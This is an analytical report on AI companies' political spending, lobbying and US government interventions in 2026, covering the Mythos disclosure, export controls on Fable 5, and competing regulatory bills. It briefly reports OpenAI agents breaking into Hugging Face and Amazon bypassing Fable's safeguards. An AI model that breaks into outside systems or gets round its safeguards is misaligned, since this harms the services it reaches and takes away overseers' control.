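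The few large bets in November went badly. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future's side lost there, and that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost too. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation. That is too strong, because Republicans in general had a bad night. Democrats won control of Congress, helped by voters' anger about AI data centers, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). But voters angry about electricity bills or a noisy data center nearby don't necessarily want companies to train frontier models more slowly. In one survey of more than 6,000 people, cited by Rogelberg, AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues.

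A super PAC's high win rate shows mainly that it is good at picking safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that crypto and AI super PACs won every race in which their candidate was the favourite, but that most of their money in competitive races backed losers. Fairshake, for example, advertised a success rate of about 92%, but won only 10 of the 18 competitive races it entered, including primaries. Money spent on safe seats doesn't change who wins, but it may earn the winner's goodwill.

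### Lobbying expenditure by company

Companies must report their federal lobbying every quarter. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) compiled the reports for April to June, and the Tech Oversight Project reproduced its figures for January to March.

| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $6.0 million |
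| Alphabet (Google's parent) | $4.1 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $2.6 million | $3.0 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $2.0 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.3 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |

According to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying from July to September, still more than any other large technology company. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft lobby on many issues besides frontier AI, such as online child safety, so their totals overstate what they spend on lobbying about frontier AI.

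The specialist AI companies spend less but are catching up. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent only $360,000 and OpenAI $560,000, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The Project On Government Oversight's (POGO's) *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia spent a combined $7.5 million or so from July to September 2026, 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. POGO's totals can't be added to the table because they imply about $6.1 million for the second quarter, while Issue One's figures for the same three companies total $4.4 million.

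By late June, groups that favoured AI safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections, and those that favoured fewer restrictions on industry had spent $22 million, according to figures in Rogelberg. Brendan Steinhauser, an advocate of AI regulation, wasn't quite right when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic also gave Public First Action about 11 times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year.

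### Access and returns

Donations do little to change how legislators vote. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, 2003) reviewed nearly 40 studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the tests, contributions had either no statistically significant effect or the opposite of the expected effect. Donors often support politicians who already agree with them, so a simple comparison of donations and votes tends to overstate money's influence.

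Political donations seem to help people get meetings with senior officials. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with a liberal advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet with group members who had donated to political campaigns. The researchers randomly chose which offices were told that the attendees were donors and which were told only that they were local constituents. The member of Congress or chief of staff took part 12.5% of the time when the office was told they were donors, compared with 2.4% when it was not. Including other senior staff, the figures were about 19% and 5.5%.

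Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a correlation, though the gap is based on a small number of meetings. The experiment also did not test whether the visitors changed anyone's mind. Access is probably worth less to the head of a frontier developer than to an ordinary donor. The White House invited Altman and Amodei to a meeting in May 2023, more than two years before either super PAC network existed.

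Lobbying can be worth paying for even if it rarely works. Karam Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, collected data on federal energy legislation and energy companies' lobbying in the Congress of 2007–2008. Kang then estimated a model in which companies choose how much to spend to make a policy more or less likely to pass. The spending had a very small effect on a policy's chances, but the average return was over 130%. The two findings fit together because policies can be worth so much:

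return = (change in probability × value of the policy − cost) ÷ cost

For example, if a policy is worth $100 million to a company, and $100,000 of lobbying raises its chance of passing by 0.23 percentage points, the expected gain is $230,000 and the return is 130%. Meng and Rode estimated a much larger effect for the carbon cap, 13 percentage points, but that was for all the lobbying on one exceptionally contested bill.

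The sums at stake in AI are larger still. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, so a rule that cut either company's value by 1% would cost its shareholders about $10 billion. Even a poor chance of blocking the rule would justify spending far more on lobbying than either company has. A company that wants a slowdown for the public's benefit cannot justify its spending the same way, because most of the benefit would go to other people.

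### Influence that the filings miss

Spending reports leave out much of what companies do to influence policy. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences US regulation. The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider (15 interviews), followed by advocacy, which includes lobbying (13), and influence over academic research (10). Nine described companies controlling what information reaches policymakers, seven mentioned the media, and seven mentioned officials' deference to prestigious companies.

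The experts worried mainly that this influence would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Stigler, by contrast, had emphasised the danger of rules that keep out newcomers. The interviews record what informed people believe, but they do not measure how often each method works.

Federal agencies usually ask for public comments before they make a rule, and companies with technical expertise could in theory swamp them with evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this by analysing 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources. The study therefore found little sign that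 companies dominate the evidence through comments alone.

But this study examined only what went into the process, so a short request from a large company may still have more influence than a well-referenced one from a university. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues cite found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, though a separate analysis of 854 rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

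### The advantage of the status quo

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the broadest study of lobbying in Washington, followed a random sample of 98 federal lobbying issues over four years. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues also interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. By the end, policy had not changed on roughly 60% of the issues, but where it did change, the change was usually substantial. The side with more money was hardly any more likely to win.

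Baumgartner and colleagues found a weak link between money and results, partly because rich and poor groups often lobby on the same side. They also argue that existing policy reflects the advantages that powerful groups won in the past, so those groups mostly need to defend it. The study could not capture issues that never reached the agenda, which is where the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought AI companies had the most influence. The weak link therefore doesn't mean that money is harmless.

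A bill that would place a new restriction on AI must survive every stage, while its opponents need to stop it only once. Suppose a bill has to get through two committees, two floor votes and the president, with a 70% chance each time. Its overall chance is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Supporters who spend enough to make one stage certain raise that to only 24%, while opponents who make one stage impossible reduce it to zero. Equal budgets therefore don't give the two sides equal chances, and Public First Action would need to achieve more with each dollar than Leading the Future.

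Leading the Future benefits from congressional inaction on some issues but not others. There is no federal limit on training frontier models, so the network can win on that issue if Congress does nothing. On preemption, it needs a new law, because state laws stay in force unless Congress overrides them. The Senate had already refused to do so in July 2025.

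## Warnings about new models and the US government's reviews in 2026

Federal officials can also act on AI without waiting for Congress. In April 2026 Anthropic told officials, and then the public, that its unreleased model was dangerous. By July the Trump administration had forced Anthropic's best models off the market for almost three weeks and persuaded OpenAI to hold back its own, but neither intervention stopped anyone from training a model.

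### The Mythos disclosure

On April 7 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic said it did not plan to release the model generally, but it gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

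Anthropic was already discussing the model with US officials. In the announcement, it argued that the United States and its allies needed to keep a "decisive lead" in AI and that governments should help assess the risks, but it did not ask anyone to slow AI down.

Outsiders could check much of this warning because partners had used the model for weeks and software maintainers had patched the flaws that Anthropic described. The 2023 statement on extinction contained nothing comparable that officials could test.

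On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting about Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said the aim was to make sure the bankers knew about the cyber risks, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell called the meeting "undoubtedly a reflection" of Anthropic's talks with the government, and the timing makes that likely. So at this point the government was alarming the banks, and the banks weren't pressing it to act.

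### Voluntary testing and a postponed order

On May 5 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that used to be the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

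Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change in White House policy, though MeriTalk noted that CAISI's predecessor had already announced similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The agreements do not let CAISI block a release.

After Mythos debuted, the White House was also considering an executive order on frontier models, according to Fortune (2026). President Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but postponed the signing hours beforehand. Semafor reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March, had lobbied against the order, while OpenAI supported it. Trump told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it," according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026).

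President Trump signed a revised order on June 2. It cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Anthropic says it spent ten weeks working with officials on the approach behind the order, but it has not said which terms it asked for, so its influence on the text is harder to see than that of the order's opponents.

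The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order says that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

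The test measures only cyber capabilities, so a model would not qualify just because it greatly sped up AI research, even though that ability matters most to the speed of development.

### The export order against Fable and Mythos

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company.

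Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also contacted officials. On June 12 officials spent hours trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. That evening the Commerce Department sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it cut off both models for all users.

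The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), both grounds were novel because Commerce had apparently never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology and had long advised companies that remote use of software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and the case was still pending when the controls ended.

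So the United States had a binding limit on two frontier models for 18 days, which is step 4 on the scale. The June 2 order had ruled out licensing only under its own framework and did not change export law.

On June 26, Commerce let some US organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and CAISI had tested it. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to some future models, quick warnings about failed safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research.

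Anthropic said the flaw was minor. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same software vulnerabilities that Fable had found, and every model it tried could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who reviewed the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". Anthropic had an interest in calling the flaw minor, but a fairly narrow fix was enough to bring Fable back, which supports its claim.

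Officials worried about even small flaws in Mythos's safeguards. One told Axios that no other company's model had reached Mythos's level, so a flaw in its safeguards could expose more than a flaw in theirs. Anthropic had made much of the argument for that view in April.

The officials quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June 2 order, which was voluntary, and had dismissed Amazon's findings. The White House said it had already threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked that access without needing a threat.

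Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that some observers suspected a grudge, because the Department of War had named Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was unrelated. Bad relations probably made a compromise harder, but Anthropic had also turned down the government's request to withdraw the model voluntarily.

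### The request to OpenAI

Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source cited in the article said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, not a general move towards heavier regulation.

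OpenAI complied and opened a preview on June 26 to about 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called this a short-term step and said such a process should not become the long-term default. CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9.

A White House official denied that the government had cleared the release, saying in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted." This was formally true, and OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the Anthropic order. But OpenAI agreed to the limit two weeks after the government had shut down a rival's models. One person familiar with the Anthropic order had called it "a de-facto licensing regime" and predicted that companies would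 not defy the White House again.

| Measure | Legal basis | Voluntary? | Delay to release | What ended the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements, May 5 | Agreements with each company | Yes | None specified | Not applicable |
| Executive order, June 2 | Presidential order to agencies | Yes | Review of up to 30 days | Not applicable |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | Export control law | No | 19 days for Fable; at least 14 for Mythos | New safeguard, CAISI tests, promises to the government |
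| GPT-5.6, June 26 | None; a request | Formally | 13 days | More CAISI tests and meetings |

### Training continued

The government restricted who could use these models but did not stop the companies from developing new ones. The export order did not mention training or restrict Anthropic's other models. Anthropic introduced another model, Claude Sonnet 5, at about the time the controls ended. OpenAI's limit applied only to the launch of a finished model. OpenAI did pause some training later that summer, but it did so because its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

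The ban on foreign staff using Mythos 5 may have slowed Anthropic's research slightly, because the company relies on Claude to write most of its code and employs many people born abroad. But those employees could still use older models, and the ban lasted only two weeks.

Anthropic's own caution delayed public access for longer than either intervention did. It announced Mythos Preview in April but did not offer the public a model of that class until it released Fable 5 nine weeks later. It kept developing new models during those weeks too.

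Anthropic estimated in June that the length of tasks models can handle was doubling every four months. At that rate, even a 19-day halt to all frontier training would have shortened the tasks that later models could handle by only about a tenth.

### What moved the government

Anthropic's disclosure probably explains why the government acted in the spring. It led to the bank meeting and the executive order, though the order's terms were weaker than the draft's. If Anthropic had kept quiet, officials would probably have learned of the danger within months anyway, since OpenAI reported in June that GPT-5.6 was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws, using about a third as much output.

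Companies' warnings about their own models played a smaller role in the two summer interventions. Amazon's report about Anthropic's model led to the first, and the capability of GPT-5.6 led to the second. By mid-July, officials were privately admitting that a completely hands-off approach was untenable, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

### Why this route is unreliable

An AI model's hacking ability is unusually easy to demonstrate, because experts can check whether a browser flaw it finds is real. Officials also already feared cyberattacks on banks. A company warning about AI improving itself would find it harder to point to a single fact that alarmed officials. Officials might also stop responding if several warnings came and no disaster followed.

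The route also depends on the discretion of a small number of people. A few phone calls postponed the June order, and two more weeks of argument made its review much shorter. The administration finished its testing framework in August but decided not to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework does not clearly define what counts as a state-of-the-art model or a national security risk. It excludes open models, which anyone can download and no government can recall after release. Officials asked companies to submit models close to release, when most of the training is over.

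Anthropic learned that the government can use the same powers against the company that warned it. On the day access to Fable 5 was suspended, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Other companies may decide it is safer to say less about what their models can do, which would leave officials with fewer warnings to act on. Members of Congress have since proposed putting such reviews into law, so that they would no longer depend on a private letter or a phone call.

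## Lobbying Congress in 2026: three proposals, a leaked draft and no law

Over about five weeks in June and July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. All three wanted outsiders to test the most powerful models, but they disagreed about who should make the final decision. Six months after the first plan, Congress had not passed a law, and Anthropic had angered many of its allies with its own draft bill.

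### Amodei's aviation agency

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency laws had suited the years when the risks of AI were still vague, but that Mythos's hacking ability showed the need for binding rules. He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs before they enter service. Developers would have to let a qualified outsider test any model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release.

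The detailed terms are in the Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency could act against such a developer in four situations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
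- The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

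This is softer than the comparison with aviation suggests. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* said Amodei's agency could block a release immediately, from its first day. The framework instead offers legislators a range of options, including one in which the agency must sue to get any remedy, and it allows for lighter regulation at first.

None of the listed remedies would stop a training run, though a ban on releases could slow a company by cutting off revenue that pays for its next model. Amodei wrote that more aggressive measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than an airplane.

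### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on July 14. He proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices US stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. The new body would set benchmarks and treat any model that passed them as a frontier model, whatever country it came from. At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the review tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

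This plan is the most open to the charge of regulatory capture because the companies would provide most of the money. As a partial answer, Hassabis told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), that independent members would hold a majority on the board, and he also wanted the body eventually to write tests that the companies had not seen.

Hassabis's proposal, unlike Amodei's in June, explicitly mentions slowing development. Hassabis wrote that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers "if deemed necessary". He did not say who would decide whether a slowdown was necessary or whether a developer could refuse.

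Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the plan, and two other rivals, Altman and Elon Musk, spoke well of it, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). Their praise committed them to little, because the plan's first stage called for roughly the same voluntary 30-day review as President Trump's June order.

Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of the year and said signals from the administration were "very positive". Three days after he published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal developed with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*).

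### Altman's forum and OpenAI's call for federal rules

In a *Financial Times* article on July 1, Altman called for a US-led international forum that would set standards, analyse AI's capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules. One of his models was the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Governments and independent experts would take part, and a member that broke the rules would presumably lose access.

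That penalty would matter to a country that depends on American AI, but much less to a developer that has its own frontier model. Altman said the forum could guard against commercial pressure to race unsafely, but did not say it could stop anyone from training. The forum might also leave out the most important rival. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that when AI executives discussed the idea with world leaders at the G7 summit in June, OpenAI's Chris Lehane described it as a way for democratic countries to work together.

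OpenAI published a separate blueprint for the United States eight days before Anthropic's framework. The two companies differed on the central question of whether an evaluator could block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's evaluator could not.

By September OpenAI was asking for more. Lehane called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, and said Congress should pass them before it adjourned. He wanted governments to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement and agree on when development should slow or stop. He also said OpenAI expected to support legislation that materially raised safety standards, but he did not endorse any bill in Congress, although he had endorsed the four in California.

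### The bill Anthropic circulated

Congress already had a bill to consider, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). It grew out of a June discussion draft that would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

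On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft of a different bill, which Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own and said it represented the proposals in its June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its models. The developer could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would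 have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

To act on such a report, Commerce would have to petition a federal court, which could halt the model for 45 days (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). No other federal agency could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model on its own (陈, 2026, *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*). The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Developers would have 15 days to report a serious incident, as they do in California.

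This test depends heavily on how a judge reads "imminent". For example, suppose a model had a 2% chance of enabling an attack within the next year that would kill 100,000 people. The expected toll would be 2,000 deaths, 40 times the threshold, but a judge might well decide that the attack was not imminent.

The table is based on the comparison with the July version of the FRONTIER Act in Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

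| Clause | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Required | Required |
| Who may evaluate | Registered evaluators who certify themselves | Evaluators subject to standards and licensing |
| Blocking a model | Commerce must win a court order | Fewer obstacles |
| State laws on frontier AI | Mostly overridden | Mostly overridden |
| State action to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Barred | Not barred |
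| Child-safety laws | Left alone | Left alone |
| Company security, escaped models and automated AI research | Stronger provisions | Weaker provisions |

### Whether the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop

Many AI safety advocates thought it would. Under the draft, the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to consider how an order to block the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model in use. He thought the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is under existing law, partly because the bill would also restrict the states.

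Critics also worried about the evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that, without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules later.

The June framework had addressed several of these problems. It suggested licensing or rating evaluators and assigning them to companies at random, so companies could not choose a lenient one. It also said Congress should not override state laws unless the federal rules met or exceeded the framework's strongest measures. The draft kept one of the framework's options, enforcement through the courts, but dropped much of what was meant to make the evaluations trustworthy. So Anthropic's statement that the bill represented the framework was only partly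 right.

The best argument for the draft is the June export order against Fable 5. The draft would have made officials prove their case to a judge, and they might well have failed, because the flaw seems to have been minor. Anyone who thinks the order was arbitrary will see this requirement as a strength, but it would also delay officials who had good reason to act. Another strength of the June framework is that it would give evaluators unredacted risk reports, access to the company's most capable models, and wide freedom to publish criticism.

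Fear of political abuse is a good reason to involve a court. It doesn't justify having the court weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available, or letting evaluators certify themselves.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, thought the draft showed that Anthropic feared the government's power over Anthropic more than the government's inability to control everyone. The events of June may have strengthened that fear, but Anthropic already held the position in 2024, when it asked California not to act before any harm occurred unless a catastrophe was imminent.

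After several days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In a statement reproduced by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said Anthropic had shared the text with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas written as a bill. He added that the draft did not include everything the company wanted, and that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn Amodei's newer ideas about pacing into legislation.

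Mowshowitz was not satisfied, because legislators treat a company's draft as what the company is asking for. His objection is fair, since a legislator who wanted stricter rules than Anthropic's would have had to explain why the AI company best known for safety had not asked for them.

### The bills of December

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

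| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What the government could block | Dangerous models | Any advanced model it has not approved | Release of models it finds unacceptably dangerous |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Not the bill's main tool, which is licensing | Yes |
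| Limit on how fast capabilities grow | No | No | Yes, if the regulator imposes one |
| Status in early December 2026 | Revised House bill, no Republican sponsor | New Senate bill from Democrat Adam Schiff | House discussion draft, one Republican backer |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to what Altman asked the Senate for in 2023, because developers would need government approval before releasing an advanced model. It would be a binding limit, step 4 on the scale. But a company waiting for approval could keep training its next model, as OpenAI and Anthropic did during the interventions of June 2026.

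Only the SAFE AI Act directly addresses the speed of development. Its sponsors are Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. Under the bill, CAISI, the Commerce Department body that already tests models, could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing them. It could also require a set level of human oversight, and so could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Evaluators would test models before companies used them in-house, which most of the earlier proposals did not require.

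CAISI could enforce a limit on capability growth only if it could measure capability reliably. Computing power is easier to measure, but a limit on it would miss improvements in algorithms.

The bill's timetable is a bigger weakness. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of tasks AI can handle kept doubling every four months, as Anthropic estimated in June, it would grow about 23-fold before they did:

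2^(18/4) ≈ 23

Amodei and OpenAI had both talked about growth limits throughout the autumn, which may have helped put them on the agenda. But in October Anthropic was still unsure how to write such a limit into law, and by December the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act had drafted one.

### Why no law followed

Congress took nine years to pass a tobacco law after Philip Morris began asking for one, so the lack of an AI law by December, after six months, is weak evidence that the executives' lobbying failed. However, AI is changing much faster than cigarettes.

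The Trump administration had little reason to hurry. In public it championed deregulation and resisted anything like "an FDA for AI", the FDA being the agency that approves new drugs. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dismissed Amodei's plan as a "DMV for AI", comparing it to the state offices that issue driving licences (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Officials had also found that they could restrict a model without a new law. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration was already doing. A law might have given the White House firmer powers, but it would also have set conditions on their use.

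Congress also had little time left to pass a law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Republican John Kennedy was preparing a bill for an AI "kill switch", Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Republican Josh Hawley had a safety bill, but none had a date for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing together in 2023, were pressing congressional leaders to vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Bills that don't pass before the Congress elected in November meets in January must start again. Democrats will control the new Congress, so they can expect better terms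 by waiting.

Another Senate bill may have had better prospects because Republican John Thune, who helped write it, was the majority leader and could schedule a vote. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. Newsquawk (2026), citing a report by the news outlet Punchbowl based on anonymous sources, said that Thune, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing one when disagreements with Anthropic put the deal on hold.

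If those sources are right, this is the clearest sign of a company's influence over Congress in 2026, and that influence delayed a bill. But the report does not describe the disagreements. Anthropic may have wanted stronger rules, more protection from the government, or both.

The other companies did not agree on an alternative. Anthropic wanted a way to block models, OpenAI's June blueprint did not give its evaluator that power, and Hassabis preferred to start with voluntary reviews. OpenAI's president had also helped fund a super PAC network that opposed stricter rules. A legislator seeking the industry's support would have had trouble telling which bill would get it.

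Many supporters of regulation also distrusted the AI companies asking for it. On September 16 a coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders that the government, "not AI companies", should set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). The coalition also urged Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. From the opposite side, Sacks had accused Anthropic in 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025).

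The leak, a month after the coalition's letter, gave both groups new material for their arguments. On state laws, the bills then moved away from Anthropic's draft. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, but the revised version would let stronger state laws stand. The backlash may have contributed to this change, although Democrats had also just won control of Congress and Obernolte was no longer formally a sponsor.

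## Public calls for a coordinated slowdown in 2026

While Congress debated, the heads of the leading AI companies also argued their case publicly. In January 2026, two of them said they would prefer a slower pace if everyone else slowed down. By the end of November, OpenAI's leaders were proposing a shared limit on AI capability and a way to measure it. Days later, a co-founder of Anthropic publicly criticised the measure.

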